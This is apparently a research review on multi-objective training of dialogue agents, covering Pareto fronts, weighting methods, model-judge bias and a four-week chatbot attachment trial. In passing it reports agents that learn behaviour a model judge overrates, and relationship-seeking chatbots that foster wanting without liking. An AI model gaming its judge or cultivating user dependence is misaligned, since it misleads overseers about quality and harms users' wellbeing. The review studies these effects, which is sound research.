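No selection rule can choose a reply that isn't among the candidates. If only one in 1,000 of the policy's replies contains a request for ten minutes, a set of 16 candidates will include that request 1.6% of the time. An even chance of including it would require 693 candidates. In general, best-of-N can make a reply at most N times as probable as before. Reinforcement learning can increase the probability much more, because each round makes a good reply slightly more probable, and the policy then generates it more often in the next round.

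A trade-off that appears under selection may therefore come from the policy rather than the task. If every candidate either insists or gives up, the agent will seem to have to choose between getting help and being liked. Selection can also hide a real trade-off. The imitation model's scores barely traded off, but its candidates might all have been polite and moderately firm, in which case no reward model could have selected a reply that achieved the goal by damaging the relationship.

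*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that the reward model's accuracy also limits how good the chosen replies can be with any selection method, because the system never observes their true quality.

Strategies that take several turns are harder for best-of-N selection to find. Suppose an agent would do best to ask about the teammate's week, then offer some help, then make a small request. If the policy takes each step 5% of the time, it would complete the sequence about once in 8,000 conversations. With 16 candidates per turn, at least one would take the right step 56% of the time, so selection could complete the sequence in about 18% of conversations. But the reward model would have to score the first two steps highest before either has brought the agent closer to its goal.

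## How can the range of trade-offs be mapped, and a point on it chosen?

Each selection rule or reward formula produces an agent with one balance between task success and relationship quality. To see what other balances are possible, developers can test several agents, or one agent at several settings, and compare the results on both goals. They can then discard some results without deciding how much each goal matters.

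### Dominance and the Pareto front

Let T be an agent's average task success and R its average relationship quality. Agent A dominates agent B if

T(A) ≥ T(B) and R(A) ≥ R(B), and at least one of the two is strictly greater

Agent A dominates agent B if it does at least as well on both task success and relationship quality, and better on at least one. Anyone who wants more of both then has a reason to prefer A to B, whatever their priorities. The choice is therefore only among the agents on the Pareto front, those that no other agent in the set dominates.

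The gated reward of Ultes and Maier, in which satisfaction counts only if the task succeeds, makes a good example. These are the averages for all eleven weights:

| Weight on success | Success rate | Interaction quality (1 to 5) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.80 | 2.75 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.73 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 2.78 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 2.79 | – |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 2.59 | 0.3 |
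| 0.5 | 0.86 | 2.66 | – |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 2.54 | – |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 2.49 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 2.31 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 2.28 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 2.31 | 0.6 |

Only three settings remain, and neither extreme is among them. Even someone who cared only about satisfaction would do slightly better with a weight of 0.3 on success than with a weight of 0.

The front depends on which candidates are compared. If we add the results for the ungated reward, its success-only setting joins the front because its success rate of 0.90 is the highest, although its interaction quality is only 1.96.

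The differences between settings are also small, given that each success rate is an average over only five policies. At a weight of 0.3, the five policies' success rates ranged from 0.77 to 0.91, a much wider spread than the three percentage points separating the settings on the front. Two of the five policies succeeded more often at 0.3 than at 0.6, although the average was higher at 0.6. With five new policies, the front might well contain different settings.

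### Balanced agents that a weighted sum misses

Suppose we have three agents, with both goals scored from 0 to 10. A pushy agent scores 9 for the task and 2 for the relationship, a deferential one scores 2 and 9, and a balanced one scores 5 and 5. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With a weight of w on the task, their weighted sums are

pushy: 2 + 7w

balanced: 5

deferential: 9 − 7w

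When w is 0.5, the pushy and deferential agents both score 5.5. At any other weight, one of them scores higher, so no weight makes the balanced agent the winner. On a graph of the two goals, the balanced agent lies below the straight line between the other two, on a concave stretch of the front. If it scored 6 on both goals, it would lie above the line and win at any weight between about 0.43 and 0.57.

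This can happen with real results too. In the table above, the line from the 0.3 setting to the 0.6 setting passes through an interaction quality of 2.71 at a success rate of 0.86. The 0.5 setting reaches only 2.66, so no weighted sum of the measured scores would select it. (Training did produce it, because the training reward also included the gate and a penalty for each turn.)

How much this matters depends on whether the developer cares about averages or about individual conversations. A company could toss a coin before each conversation to choose between the pushy agent and the deferential one. It would average 5.5 for both task success and relationship quality, more than the balanced agent scores on either. But in half of the conversations, the customer would get an agent that scores 2 for the relationship, and in the other half, one that hardly does its job.

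A developer who wants every conversation to go reasonably well needs a non-linear rule. Gates and products are examples, and Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. For scores a and b, it is

M = ((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lower score counts for more. At the limit of 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, √(ab), and as p goes to minus infinity it gives the lower score alone:

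| Agent | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Balanced | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Deferential | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2 |

Taking the minimum of the two scores only makes sense if their scales are comparable. On SOTOPIA's scales, where the goal score goes up to 10 and the relationship score only to 5, the relationship score would nearly always be lower, so the goal score would hardly affect the result.

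Tu and colleagues tried rewarding each reply by the lower of its two scores, in emotional support and in price negotiation. For each turn, a model wrote eight candidate replies, and a Llama model scored them from 0 to 1 for task progress and for relational quality. The researchers paired the reply whose lower score was highest with the reply whose lower score was lowest, and trained on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

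In emotional support, task progress rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and relational quality from 0.47 to 0.71, compared with a model that had learned to imitate human supporters. The average of the lower of the two scores rose from 0.37 to 0.64. In negotiation, where the starting model was already fairly balanced, this average rose only from 0.58 to 0.66.

These results come from single replies to conversations written by people. When the models held whole support conversations with a simulated user, the lower of the two scores averaged 0.15 for the imitation model, 0.29 for the model trained with the minimum, and 0.32 for the original model before any imitation training. Most of the gain may therefore have come from repairing damage caused by the imitation training. The main experiments also didn't test ranking replies by the sum of the two scores, so they don't show that the minimum itself helped.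 The same Llama model produced both the training and test scores.

### Comparing whole fronts

If two methods each produce a range of agents, developers need a way to compare the ranges. The usual measure is hypervolume. With two goals, it is the area of the graph that a method's results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. For the three invented agents and a reference point of (0, 0), the area is

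2 × 9 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 41

Without the balanced agent, the hypervolume would be 32, so that agent raises the hypervolume even though no weighted sum would select it. But the hypervolume also depends on the reference point. If that point were (2, 2), the pushy and deferential agents would add nothing, since each has one score of exactly 2, and the whole area of 9 would come from the balanced agent.

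Hypervolume also doesn't show whether changing the weights has the expected effect. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, report two more measures. Span is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on a goal across all the weights tested. Reversals are steps at which a goal gets more weight but its score falls. Ultes and Maier's gated agent has a span of 0.08 for success and 0.51 for interaction quality, with four reversals in ten steps for each. The weight gives rough control over the whole range, but a single step often moves a score the wrong way.

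### Many balances without many training runs

Training a separate policy for every weighting takes a lot of training, so researchers have long looked for alternatives. Ultes and colleagues trained a single dialogue policy for all weightings by picking new weights at random for each dialogue. They needed 3,000 dialogues per domain to cover nine weightings, compared with 9,000 for separate policies.

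Work on language models in 2023 and 2024 added several other methods. Rewarded Soups trains one policy for each reward, then takes a weighted average of their parameters. A developer who wants to favour task success might give the task policy a weight of 70% and the relationship policy 30%. Personalized Soups applies the same idea to the preferences of individual users. The averaging takes almost no computation, but an equal average of two policies' parameters may not produce behaviour halfway between theirs.

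Rewards-in-Context puts the desired scores in the prompt. A developer might request a helpfulness score of 8 and a humour score of 3, and the model has learned to write replies that match such requests.

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) extends DPO to two goals. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, explain its formula. Applied to our two goals, the raters choose the reply that is better for the task, and a reward model scores the relationship. Training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, with this number in place of the difference in scores:

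z = (β × d − (1 − w) × m) / w

Here d is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply than that of the rejected one, m is the preferred reply's lead in relationship score, and w is the weight on the task. If the raters' choices reflect a certain lead in task score, training should settle where z equals that lead. Rearranging gives

β × d = w × task lead + (1 − w) × relationship lead

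MODPO is a weighted sum in another form. Suppose the reply that raters preferred is 2 points better for the task and 3 points worse for the relationship. If the task has weight w = 0.75 and the relationship has weight 1 − w, the weighted difference is 0.75, and training favours that reply. If w is 0.5, the difference is −0.5, and training favours the other reply, even though the raters rejected it.

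MODPO still needs a training run for each weight, so Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether a few trained models could substitute for the rest. They trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, at six weights between helpfulness and harmlessness, then tried to approximate models trained directly at five intermediate weights. Merging the two nearest models gave scores that differed from the direct model's by an average of 1.11 points for helpfulness and 1.18 for harmlessness. Using the nearest model alone gave average differences of 1.06 for helpfulness and 2.32 for harmlessness. Merging was better overall, but at a weight of 0.9 it fell well short of the direct model's helpfulness. The researchers recommend training directly when the exact behaviour matters.

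### Newer adjustable models

More recent methods mostly train a single model to handle any weighting. *One Model for All* (2026) does this in one training run, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) chooses the training weights adversarially to make the model more reliable across the whole range. LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras, combines this approach with merging. It adds two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed:

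parameters = original + λ × first adapter + (1 − λ) × second adapter

In each training step, the same λ sets both how the adapters are mixed to generate replies and how the two rewards are weighted. The adapters therefore learn to work together at every balance between the rewards, whereas Rewarded Soups combines its policies only after training. The user can later change the balance by changing λ alone.

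Karouzos and Aletras tested which parts of this mattered by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for helpfulness and harmlessness in four ways:

| What changed during training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

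The model has a useful range only if both change together. The last row also shows why hypervolume isn't enough by itself. A model with almost no range can still cover a large area if all its settings are fairly good.

With λ at 0.5, LambdaMix scored higher on both goals than all ten single-balance models that the researchers trained for comparison, each with the same number of training replies. Its range was also much wider than that of a model given the weights as text in its prompt, which had spans of 0.30 and 0.38. However, on the Olmo 3 model, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

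Adjusting the weights controls the model's average behavior but may fail on a single prompt. When asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the model became more helpful as the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, but its harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8.

Other methods leave the language model unchanged and adjust its choice of words as it writes. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses one reward model per goal, with weights set by the user. *MATO* (2026) compares several methods on helpfulness and humour. Trained methods such as Rewards-in-Context gave a smooth, evenly spread set of trade-offs, but lower overall quality than methods without training. Stating the preference in the prompt gave good replies but poor control. *MATO*'s own method, which combines separate word probabilities for each preference, did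 well on both quality and control.

Most of these methods still optimise weighted sums, so they can miss concave parts of the front. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) tries to reach those parts by evolving a varied population of merged models. The alternating method of Lan and colleagues avoids a fixed sum but produces only one agent, so developers can't see what they gave up.

### PADPP: an adjustable dialogue agent

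Nearly all of this work scores single replies. An exception is PADPP, a system for negotiation and recommendation dialogues (Dao and Liao, 2025, *One Planner To Guide Them All!*). At each turn, a planner based on the small language model RoBERTa picks a move, such as making a counter-offer or asking a question, and Llama 3 puts it into words. Llama 3 also plays the other party and judges whether the conversation succeeded.

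In the negotiations, the agent is a buyer with three rewards. Two of them depend on the price it offers:

price gain = (seller's price − offer) / (seller's price − buyer's price)

fairness = 0.5 − |offer − midpoint| / (seller's price − buyer's price)

If the seller wants $150 for a bicycle and the buyer hopes to pay $120, an offer of $120 earns 1 for price gain and 0 for fairness, while $135 earns 0.5 for each. The third reward, deal rate, comes from asking Llama 3 several times whether the buyer and seller have reached a deal.

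In the recommendation task, the agent has to get a user to accept a particular film, song, restaurant or dish. One reward is given for making recommendations, with a bonus for naming the target item. The other is the sentiment of the user's reply, as scored by an automatic classifier.

The planner takes the conversation and the weights as input. For each possible move, it predicts a separate future total for each reward, then picks the move with the highest weighted sum. Because the rewards stay separate until that last step, a developer can change the weights between conversations or even between turns.

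Training uses 500 simulated dialogues with randomly chosen weights. To learn faster, the planner reuses what it has learned for other weights. Suppose its predictions for a price-focused buyer score a counter-offer at 0.9 for price gain and 0.1 for the deal. Its predictions for a deal-focused buyer score accepting the price at 0.4 and 0.8. For a new buyer who weights the two equally, the counter-offer is worth 0.5 and accepting is worth 0.6, so the planner treats accepting as the better example to learn from. For a buyer who puts 0.8 on price gain, the counter-offer is worth 0.74 and accepting is worth 0.48, so the counter-offer becomes the example. Dao and Liao prove that a policy that chooses this way does at least as well as any of the earlier policies if the predictions are accurate.

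They compared PADPP with a standard reinforcement learning method and three recent dialogue planners, all of which they retrained for each set of weights. The table shows the results for negotiation, with the best of the four alternatives in each column:

| Weights | Deals: PADPP | Deals: best alternative | Chosen reward: PADPP | Chosen reward: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 42.7% | 19.4% | – | – |
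| Price gain only | 8.5% | 18.3% | 0.944 | 0.970 |
| Fairness only | 28.1% | 25.2% | 0.368 | 0.267 |
| Deal rate only | 48.9% | 36.2% | 0.165 | 0.111 |

PADPP adapted to new weights without retraining and usually beat planners trained specifically for those weights. Covering all four settings took 3.7 hours, compared with 9.9 to 15.3 hours for three of the alternatives. Two annotators compared 20 negotiations at equal weights and thought PADPP was better at reaching deals. On the buyer's benefit, it was almost level with TRIP, one of the recent planners, with 31% wins and 29% losses.

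The deal rate in the second row is low because price gain depends on what the buyer offers, whether or not the seller accepts. A buyer rewarded only for price gain can therefore keep making offers that the seller will refuse.

None of PADPP's rewards measures relationship quality. The fairness reward concerns the price, and a seller may resent a rude buyer even if the buyer pays a fair price. The user sentiment reward comes closest, but it measures the tone of one message, and that tone may have nothing to do with the agent. In one of Dao and Liao's examples, a user says they would "love to give" a comedy a try, and the agent earns a sentiment reward of 0.984 for the user's enthusiasm about the film.

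Even so, the recommendation results are informative about trade-offs:

| Domain | Equal weights: success, sentiment | Sentiment only: success, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 43.8%, 1.87 | 0.4%, 2.66 |
| Music | 67.6%, 2.70 | 30.2%, 2.48 |
| Restaurants and food | 40.3%, 2.12 | 53.3%, 2.46 |

Only films show a trade-off. With all the weight on sentiment, the agent mostly chatted about film stars and asked or answered questions, which pleased the simulated users but almost never got them to accept the film. In music, equal weights scored higher than the sentiment-only setting on both measures, even sentiment. For restaurants and food, the sentiment-only setting scored higher on both. That domain had 65 test cases, so some of this could be chance, but it would be risky to assume that a setting labelled "user sentiment" gives users the best experience.

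### Is one number enough?

PADPP keeps its rewards separate until it has to choose a move, when it combines them into one number. Researchers disagree about whether a single number would be enough throughout. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single numerical reward. They argued that such a reward can represent many kinds of goal, including weighted combinations of objectives, and they regard treating several objectives separately as a solution to a special case.

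Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the single reward is the special case, since a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one. Their examples include an agent that wants to persuade someone to do something while preserving that person's long-term trust. They make three main arguments that bear on such an agent:

- A weighted sum can't select policies on concave stretches of the front.
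- Some preferences have no numerical equivalent. An example is a lexicographic ordering, in which any improvement in the first goal, however small, outweighs any improvement in the second.
- An agent that has only ever received one total can't adapt quickly when priorities change, because it never learned how its actions affect each goal.

The first argument applies to weighted sums but not to all single numbers, since the minimum is also a single number and selects the balanced agent in the earlier example. The second argument is correct for goals that vary continuously but matters less for the scores that judges usually give. If a judge gives whole numbers on SOTOPIA's scales, ranking by 11 × goal + relationship always puts the better goal score first, because the relationship score can vary by only 10 points.

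Non-linear rules are harder to use in long conversations because applying them at each turn and adding the results can give a different reward from applying them to the totals. Suppose an agent earns 4 for the relationship and 0 for the task at one turn, then 0 and 4 at the next. The minimum at each turn is 0, so the minimums add up to 0, but the minimum of the two totals is 4. Rewarding each turn by its minimum would therefore discourage an agent from building goodwill first and making its request later. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, and the algorithm that Ultes and colleagues used depends on this property. To use a minimum over the whole conversation, a developer has to give the reward at the end or let the agent keep track of both totals.

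The third argument seems the strongest for dialogue agents. Even if a single number perfectly describes what a company wants today, the company may want something else next month. PADPP can adjust to that change, while an agent trained on one total would need retraining. Vamplew and colleagues add that, when something goes wrong, separate rewards let people check what the agent would have done with other priorities. These arguments don't prove that intelligence requires separate rewards, which was the original dispute, but a developer can keep the scores separate without settling it.

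### Who should choose?

Designers would do well to check whether the goals conflict before choosing a balance between them. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest two measurements that require little or no training: how often the two goals favour different replies in the data, and how closely the scores for the two goals correlate across the starting model's replies. In data with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different replies in only 3% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight, so the researchers say that offering users a control for this pair would be "a false choice". Helpfulness and brevity favoured different replies in 77% of pairs, and the trade-off between them was clear.

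The measurements failed on data rated by GPT-4, where they predicted little conflict but training lowered the score on the second goal at every weight. Much of the drop apparently came from long, repetitive replies, some nearly 1,000 words. Both scores rose when the researchers limited repetition. Developers who use a model to judge task success and relationship quality could easily mistake a problem like this for a real trade-off.

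If the conflict is real, developers usually settle it by default. *One Model for All* points out that standard training commits a model to one average preference chosen by the developer. Ultes and colleagues, for instance, picked their weights by hand. They note that requiring a minimum weight on success would have prevented their poor choice for Cambridge restaurants.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make this choice alone, because they are rarely experts in ethics or law and may not be responsible for how others use the system. They propose a cycle in which the developer trains policies for many possible priorities, someone responsible for the system selects one, and people review the results and adjust the choice. This would suit a deploying firm, which knows more than the developer about what a lost sale or an annoyed customer costs. The firm would need to see results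 rather than weights, because a manager can judge "88% of bookings succeed, with an interaction quality of 2.5" but not a weight of 0.6. The firm should also retest the chosen setting on new conversations, since the best-looking of eleven noisy results probably looks good partly by luck.

If users can choose the setting, the same agent could serve someone who wants a quick answer and someone who wants to talk a problem through. But Karouzos and Aletras warn that a user who can turn down harmlessness may get harmful replies, and they recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. Similarly, a user who turns up warmth might get an agent that no longer corrects mistakes.

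The agent could also choose the trade-off for the user. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* describes a system that sets the weights on emotional and cognitive support at each turn, according to what the user seems to need. Users don't have to set anything, but they may not notice when the system has misjudged their needs.

Developers could reasonably set minimum standards for honesty and safety, with firms choosing a range of balances that meet them and users adjusting the agent within that range. This works best when the user is also the person whose goodwill the agent is trying to keep. In a negotiation, the buyer sets the weights, but the seller has to deal with the resulting agent. A buyer who never expects to meet the seller again has little reason to put any weight on the relationship, so any protection for the seller has to come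 from the minimum standards.

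## Do the measured gains hold for people and over time?

A firm has to rely on the agents' measured scores when it chooses how to balance task success and relationship quality. For most of the agents trained in SOTOPIA and similar settings, one language model played the other person and another gave the scores. An agent could score well by learning what simulated partners accept and what model judges rate highly, so human ratings are an important check.

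### People's ratings of SOTOPIA-RL

Yu and colleagues asked people to rate some of their agents' conversations for goal completion. The table shows the results for three agents, including one trained with an earlier method called SOTOPIA-π. The last column gives the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's.

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | People's score | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
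| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

GPT-4o scored the combined agent 0.60 points higher than the goal-only agent, while people scored it only 0.09 higher. Yet the goal-only agent's lead over SOTOPIA-π was similar in both sets of ratings, at 0.39 points from people and 0.37 from GPT-4o. The combined agent wrote by far the longest replies, so GPT-4o may have scored it higher for length, although the researchers didn't test this.

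Four in-house annotators rated 28 conversations per agent, two from each of the 14 hard scenarios. Two annotators scored each conversation without knowing how the researchers had trained the agent. The annotators had first scored five practice conversations and discussed their disagreements.

Yu and colleagues report that the combined agent's advantage in GPT-4o's scores is statistically significant, but they give no significance test for the human scores. Roughly, if goal scores have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two averages, each over 28 conversations, has a standard error of about 0.53. The 95% confidence interval for the combined agent's lead runs from about −0.96 to 1.14. Comparing the agents scenario by scenario might narrow the interval somewhat.

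That interval contains both zero and 0.60, so the human ratings neither confirm the lead in GPT-4o's ratings nor rule it out. On the same assumption, a study would need about 175 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.60, and about 7,700 to detect one of 0.09. GPT-4o's averages also match those from the full test of 140 conversations, so the two sets of averages seem to come from different samples.

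The annotators scored only goal completion, so the human evaluation provides no evidence about the combined agent's higher relationship score. The conversations they scored were between two models, and Yu and colleagues leave testing the agent in conversations with people to future work.

### Other judges and other partners

The same researchers repeated their tests with five model judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The combined agent beat the goal-only agent with every judge, by 0.56 to 0.90 points. The lead is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o, but all five judges could share a bias, such as a preference for longer replies.

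They also tried five partners, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows goal scores on the hard scenarios:

| Partner | Imitation only | Goal reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The combined agent scored highest with every partner, although with Claude it led the goal-only agent by only 0.10. Yu and colleagues conclude that their agent had not learned to exploit a particular partner or judge. However, with GPT-4o as the partner, the combined agent scored 7.39 in this comparison but 7.17 in their main results, which suggests that these averages can vary by a few tenths of a point between runs.

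The partner mattered more for the model that Wang and colleagues retrained with SOTOPIA-RL's method. They compared it with a model that had only learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, again on the hard scenarios:

| Partner | Imitation only | SOTOPIA-RL's method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.17 | 6.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.94 | 4.68 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.49 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.11 | 4.34 |

An advantage of 1.75 points with the oldest and smallest simulated partner became a deficit of 0.77 with GPT-5.5. This isn't an exact replication, because Wang and colleagues used different training data and a different judge. Still, it shows that an agent can improve considerably with one simulated partner and get worse with another, so it's risky to assume that the gains would carry over to people.

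### What a high correlation can hide

Wang and colleagues checked their model judge against three human annotators on 100 conversations. The judge's scores correlated with the annotators' average at 0.930 for goal achievement and 0.946 for relationship change. For the model that scored individual turns during training, the correlation was 0.816 over 497 turns.

These are high figures, and they suggest that the judge can tell a good conversation from a bad one. But they don't show that it can compare two similar agents fairly. Suppose two agents are equally good and each produces half of the conversations. A judge gives exactly the scores that people would give, except that it adds b points to every conversation by the second agent. If people's scores have a standard deviation of s, then

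correlation = s / √(s² + b²/4)

With s at 2 and b at 0.6, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with people's, yet the bias alone produces a lead of 0.6 points, as large as the combined agent's lead in GPT-4o's scores. The correlation stays high because most of the variation is between successful and failed conversations, and the bias is small by comparison. Averaging over many conversations tends to cancel random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias towards one agent.

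In SOTOPIA-RL's human evaluation, GPT-4o's scores correlated most strongly with people's scores for the combined agent, but GPT-4o also overrated that agent the most.

For SocialRL, the goal judge scores each conversation 0 or 1. If half the conversations succeed and people also answer yes or no, a correlation of 0.93 means the judge and people disagree about 3.5% of conversations. Full SocialRL beat the best constant weights by 2.4 percentage points, so a few disagreements that all favoured full SocialRL could account for its lead. They could hardly account for its 10.8-point gain over the untrained model, unless the judge is much less accurate for trained agents. The audit can't rule out that possibility because Wang and colleagues don't say which agents produced the 100 conversations.

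### Training can make a judge less reliable

There is some reason to expect a judge to be less accurate for trained agents. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) describes how researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, first to imitate GPT-4's conversations and then to imitate its own most successful ones. GPT-4 chose the conversations by scoring them for goal completion. On the hard scenarios, it then rated the trained agent almost level with an agent that ran on GPT-4 itself, but people disagreed:

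| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

GPT-4 rated the trained agent 1.42 points higher than people did, but rated the GPT-4 agent only 0.64 points higher. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's widened as training progressed, probably because the agent learned behavior that GPT-4 rated more highly than people did.

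The training did improve the agent, however. People rated it 1.91 points higher than the original Mistral on the relationship scale, even though GPT-4 had selected conversations only for how well they achieved the goal. But the original model was a weak starting point, since it participated properly in only 22% of conversations in one scenario that the researchers examined closely.

Judges have improved since 2024, but SOTOPIA-RL's results suggest that a newer judge can still overrate some trained agents more than others. Goel and Zhu (2025), in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, found that GPT-4 overrated characters' believability once the characters had a long history together. For example, it missed repeated sentences and characters who confused the current conversation with an earlier one.

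Goel and Zhu responded with a checklist of eight such failures, each of which lowers a character's score by 5 points out of 10. This made the judgements more specific but didn't remove the errors. Under one item, a character fails if it repeats its private goal word for word. A human annotator looked at 50 cases that GPT-4 had passed on this item and failed 17 of them.

### Forty conversations instead of one

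A single conversation can't show whether an agent's behaviour hurts it later. If the agent pressures a teammate into helping today, a judge can score the teammate's annoyance, but the greater harm may come next week, when the teammate declines to help.

LIFELONG-SOTOPIA comes closer to this situation by having the same two characters meet 40 times, each time in a new scenario and with a memory of earlier meetings. Some scenarios build on others. In one series, a character repeatedly asks the other to donate to charity, and someone who has already given may be less willing to give again.

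Goel and Zhu tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, and also had people play against a model. When the models received full transcripts of all earlier meetings, their scores for goal completion and believability fell as the meetings went on. The models sometimes confused their current goal with an old one, or their own character with the other character. People's scores stayed high throughout.

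The researchers fixed much of this by replacing each transcript with a 200- to 300-word summary of what happened, which negotiating tactics worked and what the character had learned about the other. GPT-4o and Gemini then kept nearly perfect scores, and Llama declined less. But many of the scenarios didn't require memory of earlier ones. When the researchers added five that did, all the models' goal scores dropped sharply, while people's did not.

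These models date from 2024, and current ones may cope much better. The more lasting limitation is that Goel and Zhu scored only goal completion and believability, so their results don't show whether the characters got on better or worse over time. The transcripts suggest that goal scores fell mainly because of confusion and poor use of memory, rather than because a partner had lost patience.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

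The best evidence on whether the gains hold for people over time comes from a trial reported by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user.

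To make these versions, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, then added or subtracted different amounts of it to vary the behaviour in even steps. They also assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and gave only some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Outcomes measured more than once are averaged over the study. All scales run from 0 to 100.

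| What people reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| They felt understood | +10.3 |
| They were sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| They relied on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| They were comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| They intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

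The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. The gap narrowed because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and gradually warmed to the others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, like those developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

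Attachment, as reflected in sadness at the end of conversations, instead grew over the month with all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. People felt less understood over the same period. The researchers distinguish "wanting" the chatbot from "liking" it, and classify 23% of participants as coming to want it more while liking it less. They estimate that the relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters. These labels describe trends in people's answers and aren't diagnoses of addiction.

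More warmth didn't always have a stronger effect. Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version, and the warmest version put some people off. The effect was also less clear in behaviour than in the questionnaires. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the share didn't differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups.

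The relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but made no detectable difference to their wellbeing over the month. For emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). A large average benefit or harm over four weeks is therefore unlikely, although a few vulnerable people could still have been harmed.

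The topic mattered slightly more, as people who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed politics. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation at the start of the month, the politics group improved and the personal group didn't change. Personal conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm. This comparison is less secure because assignment between the two studies wasn't random.

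Other chatbots may do more good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Participants had to use it twice a week, and on average used it about three and a half days a week. Their sense of belonging and resilience improved over time, while both stayed fairly flat in the control group. The Llama trial tested a general-purpose chatbot, not one designed for therapy, which may explain why its results differed.

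### Liking, dependence and a good relationship

The four-week trial suggests that the parts of relationship quality can change in different directions. Liking is how pleasant someone finds the agent. Dependence is an urge to keep using it that no longer comes from enjoyment or benefit. In a good relationship, the user gets something worthwhile from the time spent and trusts the agent about as much as it deserves. A single relationship score could stay level while a user went from enjoying an agent to depending on it.

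Researchers can measure loneliness, emotional dependence on a chatbot and problematic chatbot use separately. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week experiment with 981 people, used different scales for each. But the measures are imprecise. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), increases in people's attachment scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with whether they said they had become emotionally attached.

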